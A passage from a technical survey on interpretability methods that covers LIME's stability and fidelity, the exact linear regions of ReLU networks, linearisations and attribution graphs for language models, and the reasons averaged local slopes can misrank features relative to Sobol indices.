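The coefficient for each required word is about 1 when the model requires one word, 0.5 when it requires two and 0.3 when it requires three. LIME finds the right words, but when there are several, the coefficient understates the effect of removing one, because many altered copies of the input already lack another required word.

The opposite can happen when a text satisfies a rule in two ways. One of their examples is a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food" or contains both "about" and "everything". If all three words are present, deleting any one of them doesn't change the output. LIME still gives them positive coefficients, about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others at a large bandwidth, because it also tries copies with several words missing. In 100 runs on a review with 35 distinct words, these three stood out and the coefficients of the rest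 stayed near zero. The explanation correctly identifies the words the model uses but poorly predicts the effect of deleting one of them.

These values follow from the linearity of LIME's least-squares fit. For both texts and tables, the coefficients for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate coefficients. A random forest's explanation is therefore the average of its trees' explanations, if LIME keeps the same features for the forest and every tree.

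### Do repeated runs agree?

These formulas describe what LIME would report with a very large number of altered copies. With a limited number, two runs on the same input can differ. Mardaoui and Garreau proved a bound on how many copies are enough for text, but it grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and contains the factor exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth. The bound is too large to be of practical use, so only experiments can show whether 5,000 copies are enough.

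Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures for such experiments. Both require running LIME several times on one input. The first records the share of selected features that each pair of runs has in common. The second computes a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient in each run and records how often the intervals for the same feature overlap. The second measure is lenient because noisy coefficients have wide intervals, which overlap easily.

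They applied the measures to a model trained on about 39,000 Italian loan applications with 20 features. For one applicant, whom the model correctly classed as a good payer, they ran LIME ten times under each of two settings of the bandwidth and ridge penalty. The runs agreed under one setting, but under the other, a poor choice, the explanations changed completely from one run to the next.

More recent results suggest that repeatability is no longer the main problem for tabular data. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, trained a neural network with four hidden layers on each of eight datasets and explained it with a linear surrogate. They measured agreement between runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of coefficients are proportional. They also measured fidelity by R² and compared each input's explanation with those of its two nearest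 neighbours in the data.

| Dataset | Similarity between runs | R² of the surrogate | Similarity between neighbouring inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.886 | 0.956 |
| Ames Housing | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.976 |
| Iris | 0.994 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.997 | 0.527 | 0.812 |
| Covertype | 0.984 | 0.362 | 0.890 |
| Wine | 0.999 | 0.321 | 0.830 |
| California Housing | 0.999 | 0.297 | 0.834 |
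| Digits | 0.980 | 0.243 | 0.654 |

Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest coefficients, so small ones could still change order or sign between runs. Overall agreement is high, but the surrogate often fits the network poorly. On California Housing, LIME gives nearly the same explanation every time, yet the surrogate reproduces only about 30% of the variation in the network's outputs. This illustrates Visani and colleagues' warning that agreement between runs does not make an explanation close to the model.

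The last column matters for combining explanations. Explanations of neighbouring inputs differ much more than repeated explanations of one input, so sampling noise explains little of the difference. The rest must come from changes in the network's behaviour or from the way LIME builds its neighbourhoods, and the figures do not separate the two.

A more flexible surrogate fits better but can be less repeatable. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos propose a decision tree with softened splits. On Digits, it raised R² from 0.243 to 0.577 but lowered the similarity between runs from 0.980 to 0.816.

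None of this gives a rule for choosing the bandwidth. With a large bandwidth, features can get credit for their effects in other regions. Choosing the bandwidth with the best agreement between runs may just select a surrogate too rigid to approximate the model well.

### Faithful on average, wrong at the input

R² measures the fit over the whole neighbourhood, but someone asking about one prediction cares most about the fit at that prediction. A least-squares surrogate may not match the classifier's output there. In the two-word example, the surrogate with equal weights gave 0.35 for "not good", where the classifier gave 0.2. Least squares does not remove this error because forcing the surrogate to give 0.2 would raise its mean squared error over the four versions from 0.0225 to 0.03.

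Binning makes the problem worse for tabular data. For a linear model, the surrogate's value at the input equals the model's output at the average point of the input's bins, rather than at the input. With a slope of 10, an input value of 0.6 and a bandwidth of 1, the average inside the bin is 0.33, so the surrogate's value is about 2.7 too low.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) studied what this costs the reader. They represent each input by binary features and scale the model's output to run from −1 to 1. They then distinguish two errors, both for a surrogate g that uses at most k features to explain the prediction f(x):

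- The **fidelity error** is the average of (g(z) − f(z))²/4 over all points z in the neighbourhood.
- The **relevance error** is the average of (f(z) − f(x))²/4 over only those points z where g(z) = g(x), which are the points that the explanation cannot tell apart from the input.

For a classifier with outputs −1 and 1, the relevance error is the probability that a neighbouring point gets a different label from the input when the explanation treats the two as equivalent. Suppose an explanation attributes a loan approval to an income above $65,000 and a low debt ratio. A relevance error of 0.02 means that 2% of the neighbouring applicants whom the explanation treats as equivalent would get a different decision. This error rate is close to what people want to know when they ask why the model made a prediction.

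The relevance error is hard to minimise directly, so Koriche and colleagues looked for conditions under which a low fidelity error guarantees a low relevance error. They found that it does when the surrogate matches the model exactly at the input, which they call anchoring. If each binary feature keeps its original value with probability p, the relevance error of an anchored surrogate is at most its fidelity error divided by pᵏ.

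Points that match the input on all k features make up a fraction pᵏ of the neighbourhood, so points that are indistinguishable from the input under the explanation make up at least that fraction. An anchored surrogate outputs f(x) at all of these indistinguishable points. Its errors there are exactly those included in the relevance error, and they are also part of the fidelity error. Without anchoring, the surrogate outputs some other value at these points, so the proof fails.

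In the main experiment p was 0.73 and k was 5, which makes pᵏ about 0.21, so only about a fifth of the neighbourhood is certain to match the input on the features the explanation uses. A surrogate can fit the other four fifths well and still fit poorly on the part the user is asking about.

They compared LIME with two anchored methods of their own on neural networks for 16 datasets, using ten inputs from each dataset and 5,000 sampled points per input. LIME did not match the model's output at the input in any of the 160 cases. Its average error ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on Nomao, a classification dataset where the two classes are only 2 apart.

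LIME often had the lower fidelity error because it did not have to satisfy the anchoring condition. Its relevance error was higher than the exact anchored method's on 15 datasets and equal on the other one. The table gives the median dataset's ratio and a few individual results.

| Dataset | LIME's relevance error | Anchored method's relevance error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.043 | 0.007 | 6 |
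| Postoperative | 0.142 | 0.069 | 2 |
| Nomao | 0.405 | 0.225 | 1.8 |
| California Housing | 0.022 | 0.017 | 1.3 |
| Median over 16 datasets | | | 1.3 |

On the Nomao dataset, about 40% of the points that were indistinguishable from the input under LIME's explanation had a different label from it. Yet LIME's fidelity error was lower than the anchored method's (0.190 against 0.227). Someone who compared the two explanations by fidelity would have chosen LIME's, even though it was worse for understanding the prediction.

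Giving LIME more data did not help. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their methods had a lower relevance error with 100 points than LIME had with 100,000. Changing the neighbourhood size did not help either. LIME's error stayed about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the anchored methods as the share of features that change in the neighbourhood fell from half to about one in seven.

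The largest ratios may be misleading. Koriche and colleagues designed their methods around this measure, and results varied widely between the ten inputs from each dataset. Their classifiers also returned only labels, whereas LIME normally explains probabilities, which change more gradually and are easier to fit with a line. This last objection does not apply to the eight datasets with numerical outputs, and on seven of them LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.4 times that of the anchored methods. That disadvantage is moderate but consistent, though the anchored methods are also far from perfect, with a relevance error above 0.2 on Nomao.

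### What one explanation supports

From a single LIME explanation of tabular data, a reader may infer that the model uses a feature if its coefficient stays clearly away from zero when LIME is run again. The coefficient's sign indicates whether the model's output is higher or lower, on average over the weighted copies, when the feature is in the input's range than when it is outside it. Before relying on more than that, it is worth adding the intercept and all the coefficients and comparing the total with the model's output. A large gap means that the surrogate is wrong about the prediction it is supposed to explain.

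## When is a neural network exactly linear at an input?

Near almost every input, a neural network made of ReLU units is a linear function plus a constant. Anyone who has the weights can compute its slopes exactly, without fitting a surrogate. A LIME surrogate, by contrast, can differ from the model's output even at the input it explains.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result z if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

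ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The unit is "on" when z is positive, and it then outputs z unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. Its output is linear in z in either state, so the network's slope can change only at inputs where a unit switches between them.

### A network with four regions

Take a network with two features and two units,

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

and inputs spread uniformly over the unit square. The sum unit, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), switches on the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The difference unit, ReLU(x1 − x2), switches on the other diagonal, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Together the diagonals cut the square into four triangles of equal area, and each triangle has its own formula.

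| Triangle | Sum unit | Difference unit | Output | Slopes for x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | on | 2·x2 − 1 | (0, 2) |
| Top | on | off | x1 + x2 − 1 | (1, 1) |
| Bottom | off | on | x2 − x1 | (−1, 1) |
| Left | off | off | 0 | (0, 0) |

These triangles are the network's linear regions. The output is continuous across their boundaries, but the slopes change abruptly there. The network has no single slope on a diagonal, which rarely matters because a random input almost never falls exactly on a diagonal.

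The input (0.8, 0.7) lies in the right triangle, where the output is 2·0.7 − 1 = 0.4. Its exact local explanation gives x2 a weight of 2 and x1 a weight of 0. The zero weight is correct within this triangle because increasing x1 raises the sum unit and the difference unit by the same amount, and the network subtracts one from the other. But x1 does affect the output elsewhere. When x2 is 1, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, and when x2 is 0, the same change lowers the output from 0 to −1.

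In the left triangle both weights are zero, so half of all inputs have an explanation in which x1 has no weight. Averaging the four pairs of slopes doesn't help, as the next section shows.

### Why the same holds for deep networks

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive the formula for any number of layers. With two hidden layers, let W1 and W2 be the weight matrices, b1 and b2 the constants, and w and c the weights and constant of the final output. For a given input, write down which units are on. Then put these states on the diagonal of a matrix for each layer, D1 and D2, with a 1 for a unit that is on and a 0 for a unit that is off. Multiplying by D1 or D2 now does the same job as applying ReLU, so the layers' outputs are

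h1 = D1·(W1·x + b1)

h2 = D2·(W2·h1 + b2)

and the network's output is w·h2 + c. Substituting the first line into the second gives

f(x) = (w·D2·W2·D1·W1)·x + (w·D2·W2·D1·b1 + w·D2·b2 + c)

The first bracket is a row of slopes, one for each feature, and the second is a constant. Both stay the same as long as no unit switches.

In the small example, the rows of W1 are (1, 1) and (1, −1), b1 is (−1, 0) and w is (1, −1). With both units on, the slopes are (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2) and the constant is −1, as in the right triangle. When the difference unit is off, the second term drops out and the slopes are (1, 1), as in the top triangle. The weights are the same for every input; only the pattern of on and off units changes.

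A region has flat sides because it is the set of points that satisfy a group of linear inequalities. As long as the units in earlier layers keep their states, each unit's z is a linear function of the input, so the condition that the unit stays on or off is a linear inequality. Not every on/off pattern occurs. Sudjianto and colleagues analyze a network with two units in its first layer and four in its second. Six units could form 64 patterns, but this network has 22 regions.

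Two patterns can also share one linear function, for example when a whole layer is off, so the layers before it don't affect the output. Researchers therefore disagree about what to count as a linear region, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) collects six non-equivalent definitions. The differences are usually small. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that for typical weights most patterns have their own linear function.

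For a classifier, the score that the network computes before turning it into a probability is what is exactly linear within a region. With two classes and the usual logistic function, the slope of the probability is the slope of the score times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Two inputs in the same region can therefore have very different slopes in probability, although the ratios between the slopes for different features are the same.

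### What a fitted line blurs

Computing exact slopes requires no bandwidth, bins or random samples, but a fitted line depends on how much of the neighbouring regions the fit includes. Suppose we fit a plane to the small network by least squares, with equal weights, over a square window centred on (0.8, 0.7).

| Window extends in each direction by | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 2 |
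| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 1.74 |

The smallest window fits inside the right triangle, so the fit recovers the exact slopes. The larger windows cross the diagonal into the top triangle, where x1 has a slope of 1, so their fits give x1 a small weight. In the largest window this weight is 0.26, although x1 does not have that slope at any point there. You cannot tell from this weight alone whether x1 has a gentle effect throughout the neighbourhood or no effect on one side of a line and a strong effect on the other.

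The same thing can happen with features that the model doesn't use in the input's region. Amoukou and Brunel consider a model that outputs a1·x1 + a2·x2 when x6 is negative and a3·x3 + a4·x4 when x6 is positive. At an input with a negative x6, changing x3 or x4 alone doesn't change the output. Their SHAP values can still be nonzero, because the calculation also averages over cases where x6 is positive. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME also performs poorly on this model.

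Exact slopes also miss, at every input, any feature whose only role is to select the region. In this model, x6 determines which formula applies, but its slope is zero on both sides of the switch. SHAP and LIME use inputs from outside the region, which is why they wrongly credit x3, but this may also let them detect x6.

### What the slopes omit

The slopes at (0.8, 0.7) do not show how far the right triangle extends. With x2 fixed at 0.7, the output stays at 0.4 as x1 varies between 0.7 and 1. Below 0.7 the difference unit switches off, and the output falls with x1 until it reaches 0 at x1 = 0.3.

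For a ReLU network, this missing information is available. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the distance from an input to the nearest boundary as

distance = minimum over all units of |z| / ‖slopes of z‖

where z is the unit's value before the ReLU and the denominator is the length of the vector of its slopes at the input. At (0.8, 0.7), the sum unit has z = 0.5 and the difference unit has z = 0.1. Both have slopes of length √2, so the nearest boundary is 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.07 away. An explanation that reported this distance next to the slopes would at least tell the reader where they stop applying.

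The distance does not measure how much the formula changes at the boundary. When one unit switches in a network with a single hidden layer, the slopes change by that unit's incoming weights times its outgoing weight. The example has only two such terms, so the slopes change a lot, from (0, 2) to (1, 1). In a network with thousands of units, one switch may barely change them. Sudjianto and colleagues use this to simplify networks by merging connected regions with similar slopes. The number of regions therefore measures how often the formula changes, but not by how much.

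### How many regions do trained networks have?

In theory, the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. Hanin and Rolnick describe a known construction in which 3n + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, so 64 units are enough for about a million. But adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and constants destroyed most of the teeth.

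They then measured ordinary networks while training them on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The number of regions along a straight line through the input space stayed close to the number of units, N, falling slightly early in training and then rising again. The average distance from a random point to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, and points from the training or test images gave similar results. So a network with twice as many units should change its formula after about half the distance.

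Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions on planes in the input space, each containing the origin and two training images. The count began near N²/2 for a network with N units, or about 1,800 for 60 units, and changed little over 20 passes through the training data.

These counts are low compared with the theoretical maximum, but they describe lines and slices. For a single hidden layer of m units in general position and n features, the number of regions in the full input space is

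C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. With two units and two features this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the unit square. If there are at least as many features as units, the sum is 2ᵐ. A single layer of 60 units that reads 784 pixels therefore has 2⁶⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁸, for 60,000 training images. Nearly all of the regions must be empty.

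More recent counts of linear regions show that the training method also matters. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained a classifier with five layers of 64 units on a toy problem with two features and found 9,232 regions near the data. For image classifiers, they took a slice of the input space through three images from different classes.

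| Training method | Regions, MNIST slice | Accuracy | Regions, Fashion-MNIST slice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, with labels | 12,817 | 88% | 78,178 | 80% |
| SimCLR, without labels | 4,297 | 84% | 8,080 | 76% |
| BYOL, without labels | 3,730 | 68% | 20,946 | 76% |

Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing instead of digits. The networks trained without labels have far fewer regions, but they are also less accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Even the lowest figure in the table means thousands of different formulas on a single slice.

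Nobody can count the regions of a large network in its full input space. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports complete counts for networks trained on MNIST, but these had only 22 hidden units. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that exact counting is #P-hard, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely. For most of the definitions of a linear region, even approximating the count is NP-hard once there are two or more hidden layers.

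For explanations, the number of data points in each region matters more than the total. Sudjianto and colleagues found that networks with many more parameters than they need often have regions that contain a single training example, and they call this a critical issue. The slopes in such a region are exact, but they apply to no other example in the data. A bank could give a loan applicant the precise formula behind a decision, and it might hold for no other applicant.

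### Language models: one matrix for one text

Most large language models have no linear regions, because they use smooth units in place of ReLU. Llama 3, for example, relies on the Swish function,

Swish(z) = z·s(z), with s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

which multiplies z by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so its slope changes continuously. Language models also rescale their internal vectors (normalisation), and they mix information from different words using weights that depend on the text (attention). Neither operation is linear.

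*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to write the whole calculation as a linear one despite these operations. Each operation has the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. The method runs the model on a text and freezes every A(x) at the value it takes there. The fixed matrices then multiply together into one matrix for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's output vector, from which it predicts the next token.

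For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the result matched the model's output to about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. A later version, Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise because the match is an algebraic identity. When A(x) is computed from a text, multiplying it by that same text must return the model's output.

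The frozen matrix differs from the derivative. By the product rule, a small change dx in the input changes A(x)·x by

A(x)·dx + dA·x

where dA is the change in A(x) itself. Freezing keeps the first term and drops the second. In a ReLU network the second term is zero inside a region, since the units there do not switch, so freezing gives the true slopes. In a language model, A(x) changes with every change in the input.

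For a single Swish unit, the frozen coefficient can reproduce the output but have the wrong sign for the effect of a change in z. At z = −2, the factor s(z) is 0.119 and the output is 0.119 × (−2) = −0.238. The frozen coefficient is therefore 0.119, but the derivative is −0.091. If z rises to −1.9, the frozen coefficient predicts that the output rises to −0.226, but it actually falls to −0.247.

Golden also multiplied the ordinary derivative by the input, as is done with the frozen matrix, and the result was not close to the model's output. The derivative describes how the output changes around the input, so its product with the input need not equal the output. Of the two matrices, only the derivative is a local linear explanation in the sense of the earlier sections.

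The frozen matrix holds for only one text. Golden notes that a short distance away it becomes "extremely different", and the later version describes the models as "pointwise" linear instead of piecewise linear. Golden adds that behaviour between texts matters less for language models, because real inputs can only be sequences of tokens. That is a fair point about tiny changes to an embedding, but people who want an explanation often ask what would happen if one word were different, and the changed text has new matrices.

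Reproducing the output is also a weak test of an explanation, because infinitely many matrices turn any single input into its output, including many unrelated to how the model works. Llama 3 multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and Golden freezes one and lets the other vary. Even within Golden's approach, freezing the other quantity instead would give a different matrix that reproduces the output equally well.

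The case for these matrices therefore depends on whether they reveal something about the model. For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries per token. But Golden found that a few directions account for most of what a matrix does, and translated these directions back into words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words included "bridge", "highway" and "exit", as well as plausible next words such as "most" and "first".

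In a pilot test, Golden took a matrix from an intermediate layer of Qwen 3 8B for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into the model's processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model then continued the text with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests the matrix carries some of the phrase's meaning. However, Golden shows only one example for each of three models, and the test doesn't show that the entries of a matrix measure how much each input word matters.

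### Attribution graphs and the search for global weights

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic also freeze parts of a language model, but they look at the steps inside it. They first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The substitute consists of millions of internal units, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept. The paper calls these units "features", but "concept units" is clearer here because they are not inputs. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them, with about 235 active on a typical token.

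For a given prompt, the method freezes the attention weights and the normalisation, and adds correction terms for the substitute model's errors. The direct effect of one concept unit on another is then linear, equal to the source unit's activity times a weight. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the concept units, to the next word. When the model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to units that favour naming any sport, and another runs from "Michael Jordan" to units for basketball.

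The corrections make the graph's output match the model's exactly on that prompt, a match that is guaranteed by construction, as it is with Golden's matrices. Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to a tangent, and they tested it by changing the activity of concept units inside the model. The influence of one unit on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first unit off. A change had fairly similar effects in the frozen version and the real model one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over the following layers.

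Freezing can also hide the most important step. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a unit that is active after the "(B)" in the question. It does not show how the model selects 1945 as the correct year, because that happens through attention, which is frozen in the graph. The small ReLU network has the same problem at (0.8, 0.7), where the slopes omit x1's role in keeping the difference unit on.

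Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces such graphs for popular models with public weights. Each graph still describes one prompt.

To explain more than single prompts, Ameisen and colleagues looked for weights that do not depend on the input, such as the weight of the direct connection between two concept units. Each source unit adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal vector, and each target unit responds to a fixed pattern in that vector. The inner product of the two patterns measures their overlap and is called the "virtual weight" V. It is the same for every prompt. On a particular prompt, the source's direct effect on the target is V times the source's activity.

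Large virtual weights are often meaningless. Millions of concept units share the same internal vector, so their patterns overlap even when they are unrelated. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. Two units may have a large virtual weight between them but never be active on the same text, so the connection never affects the model's output. For example, many of the largest virtual weights for a unit that promotes the names of games connected it to concepts with no obvious link to games.

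Their main correction brings the data back in. It multiplies the virtual weight by the average activity of the source, counting each case in proportion to the activity of the target:

corrected weight = V · E[a_s·a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the activities of the source and the target, and E is the average over many texts. If the two are never active together, the corrected weight is zero, however large V is. For the games unit, the correction removed many unrelated connections and kept the most sensible ones.

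The correction has two faults. First, it can rank a source with a small virtual weight above one with a much larger weight. Suppose one source has V = 0.05 and an average activity of 40 when the target is active, while another has V = 1 and an average activity of 1. The corrected weights are 2 and 1, so the first source ranks higher. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, in which the ranking of connections depended heavily on what tends to occur together in the data. Second, the correction can miss inhibition. If one unit reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero although the effect is real. For example, the model's units for familiar names suppress units that would make it say it can't answer, and a failure of this suppression or a misfire can determine whether the model invents a fact.

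Restricting the range of inputs worked better. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the concept units that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the virtual weights between these units made sense without correction. For example, units that detect one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 feed into units for sums ending in 5. The weights describe how the model adds small numbers in general, but they cover only direct connections, not those that run through attention.

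## Why do exact local slopes not add up to a global ranking?

It seems reasonable to rank a network's features by averaging their exact slopes over every input in a dataset. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) call it natural to expect that a global phenomenon is an aggregate of local ones. They formalize this as a requirement that a feature's global importance equal the average of its local importance.

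Averaging local slopes can give a wrong global ranking even when every slope is exact. In the examples below, the features are independent, and a ranking counts as wrong if it disagrees with the total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves a feature. The averages are taken over the whole input distribution, so they have no sampling error.

### Slopes of opposite sign cancel

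One example is f(x1, x2) = x1² + 0.1·x2, with both features uniform between −1 and 1. The slope for x1 is 2·x1, which is negative for half the inputs and positive for the other half, and averages 0. The slope for x2 is 0.1 everywhere, so averaging the slopes ranks x2 first and gives x1 no importance. But x1² has a variance of 1/5 − 1/9 ≈ 0.089 and 0.1·x2 has a variance of about 0.003, so x1 accounts for 96% of the output's variance.

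If a feature is spread evenly over a range, its average slope is the change in the output between the two ends, divided by the length of the range. Since x1² equals 1 at both ends, its average slope is 0, regardless of its values in between.

The same thing happens in the small network from the previous section, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) on the unit square. The slopes for x1 in the square's four triangles are 0, 1, −1 and 0, and the triangles have equal areas, so the mean slope is 0. The mean slope for x2 is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.

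Computing the total Sobol index of x1 requires the variance of the output. Each of the two units has an average output of 1/6, so f averages 0 and its variance is the average of f². The left triangle contributes nothing to this average, and integrating f² over each of the other three triangles gives 1/24. The variance is therefore 3/24 = 1/8.

Next, hold x2 fixed and average over x1. The sum unit then averages x2²/2 and the difference unit averages (1 − x2)²/2, so the network's average output is

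x2²/2 − (1 − x2)²/2 = x2 − 1/2

The variance of this is 1/12, which is the part of the total variance, 1/8, that x2 produces on its own. The remaining 1/8 − 1/12 = 1/24 involves x1, so x1 has a total Sobol index of (1/24)/(1/8) = 1/3.

Swapping the features in the same calculation gives x1²/2 − x1²/2 = 0, so x1 produces no variance on its own and x2 has an index of 1. All of x1's influence depends on x2, and it is zero when x2 is 1/2. A third of the variance involves x1, even though its slopes average to zero.

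Engineers met this problem with the Morris method. The method starts from randomly chosen inputs, moves one feature at a time by a fixed step, and averages the change in the output per unit of step. This average can be very small or even zero if the output rises in some regions and falls in others (Sobol’ and Kucherenko, 2009, *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*). The usual remedy is to average the absolute values of the changes instead. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014, *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*) trace this remedy to Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli in 2007.

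### Steepness is not reach

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the slopes from cancelling. In the small network, the mean absolute slopes are 0.5 for x1 and 1 for x2, which ranks the two features correctly. But mean absolute slopes can still rank features wrongly in another way.

Let f(x1, x2) = x1 + 0.1·sin(50·x2), with both features uniform between 0 and 2π. The slope for x1 is 1. The slope for x2 is 5·cos(50·x2), and its absolute value averages 10/π ≈ 3.18. Ranking the features by average absolute slope puts x2 first by a factor of three, but x1 accounts for 99.8% of the output's variance. Changing x1 can move the output by up to 6.3, compared with at most 0.2 for x2.

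The mean absolute slope, multiplied by the length of the range, is the total distance the output moves up and down as the feature crosses its range. For x2, 50 waves contribute 0.4 each, for a total of 20, compared with 6.3 for x1. Doubling the frequency of the waves would double x2's score without changing its share of the variance, so there is no limit to how misleading the score can be.

A ReLU network can have ripples too. Hanin and Rolnick describe a construction that can produce a sawtooth with 64 teeth from 22 units. Suppose we add such a sawtooth in x1, with teeth 0.02 high, to the small network. Each side of a tooth has a slope of 2.56 or −2.56, and the mean absolute slope for x1 rises from 0.5 to 2.56, well above the 1 for x2, which does not change. The total Sobol indices stay at 1/3 and 1 to three decimal places. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that a trained network is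 unlikely to contain this exact pattern, but accurate slopes do not rule it out.

The ranking can fail even without ripples, as it does for f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2¹⁰⁰ with both features uniform between 0 and 1. Each term rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, so both features have a mean absolute slope of 1 and tie. But x2¹⁰⁰ stays below 0.01 until x2 reaches about 0.955, so x2 makes almost no difference for most inputs. The formulas that Sobol’ and Kucherenko give for powers of a feature imply that x1 accounts for 94% of the variance.

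Squaring the slopes instead of taking absolute values makes this example worse, because the mean squared slope is 1 for x1 and about 50 for x2. Sobol’ and Kucherenko constructed a counterexample to squared slopes with four features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The model adds up the four features, each with 1/2 subtracted, and one further term:

50·(x1 − 1/2)·(x2 − 1/2)⁵

| Feature | Total Sobol index | Mean squared slope |
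|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.289 | 1.22 |
| x2 | 0.289 | 3.26 |
| x3 | 0.237 | 1.00 |
| x4 | 0.237 | 1.00 |

x1 and x2 are equally important here because they have the same effect on their own and share the extra term. But the fifth power makes that term nearly flat in x2 in the middle of its range and steep near the ends. Squaring the slopes gives the steep parts a lot of weight, so x2 scores higher than the other three features together.

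### Data can have gaps

In the examples so far, ranking by slope overrates features that have steep slopes. A feature can also determine the output while all its local slopes are zero. Roustant and colleagues describe a feature whose values lie either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and a function that equals 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. The function changes only between the intervals, where there are no data, so its slope is zero at every data point.

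Two ReLU units are enough to build it. Take

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − 2) + 0.01·x2

with x1 spread evenly over the two intervals and x2 uniform between 0 and 1. At every data point the slopes are 0 for x1 and 0.01 for x2. Means, absolute values and squares all rank x2 first, yet x1 carries more than 99.99% of the variance.

Harel and colleagues would find it confusing if a model of loan repayment treated age as crucial overall but not as a factor for any individual. Exact slopes can produce this result if the applicants fall into two age groups with a gap between them. Such gaps are common in tabular data. A yes-or-no column coded as 0 and 1 has no values in between, but the slope at 0 describes what would happen if the value rose slightly, say to 0.01.

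A fitted line can detect the step if the neighbourhood is wide enough. A least-squares line through the whole dataset has a slope of 6/13 ≈ 0.46 for x1, although the model's slope is 0 at every data point and 1 inside the gap. LIME's default method for tabular data also detects the step, because it compares the input's bin with the rest of the column. Its coefficient for x1 is about −0.67 for inputs in the lower interval and 0.67 in the upper. But a neighbourhood that crosses the gap has to include inputs very unlike the one being explained, so the explanation describes the difference between two groups of data and is no longer local.

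### Slopes depend on units

Suppose a loan model's score rises by 0.00002 for each dollar of income and by 0.01 for each year of age. Age has the larger slope, so it ranks first. If income is instead measured in thousands of dollars, its slope becomes 0.02 and it ranks first. The model and the applicants haven't changed, and neither have the total Sobol indices, which depend only on how the output varies.

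The usual correction is to standardise the features, which multiplies each slope by its feature's standard deviation. For a linear model with independent features, this gives the right order because the squared product is the variance that the feature contributes. Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 is also common, but this multiplies each slope by its feature's range and can give a different order.

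For example, let f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, with x1 uniform between 0 and 10. Let x2 lie between 0 and 1 in 99% of cases and be uniform between 0 and 20 in the remaining 1%. The standard deviations are about 2.9 and 1.1, so the first method ranks x1 first, consistent with x1's 86% share of the variance. The ranges are 10 and 20, so the second method ranks x2 first.

One can also replace each value with its percentile in the data, which makes every feature uniform between 0 and 1. Roustant and colleagues give the example of x1 + x2, where both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each mean squared slope is 1 before the change and infinite afterwards, because near the extremes a tiny step in percentile corresponds to a huge step in value. Each feature's total Sobol index stays at 1/2.

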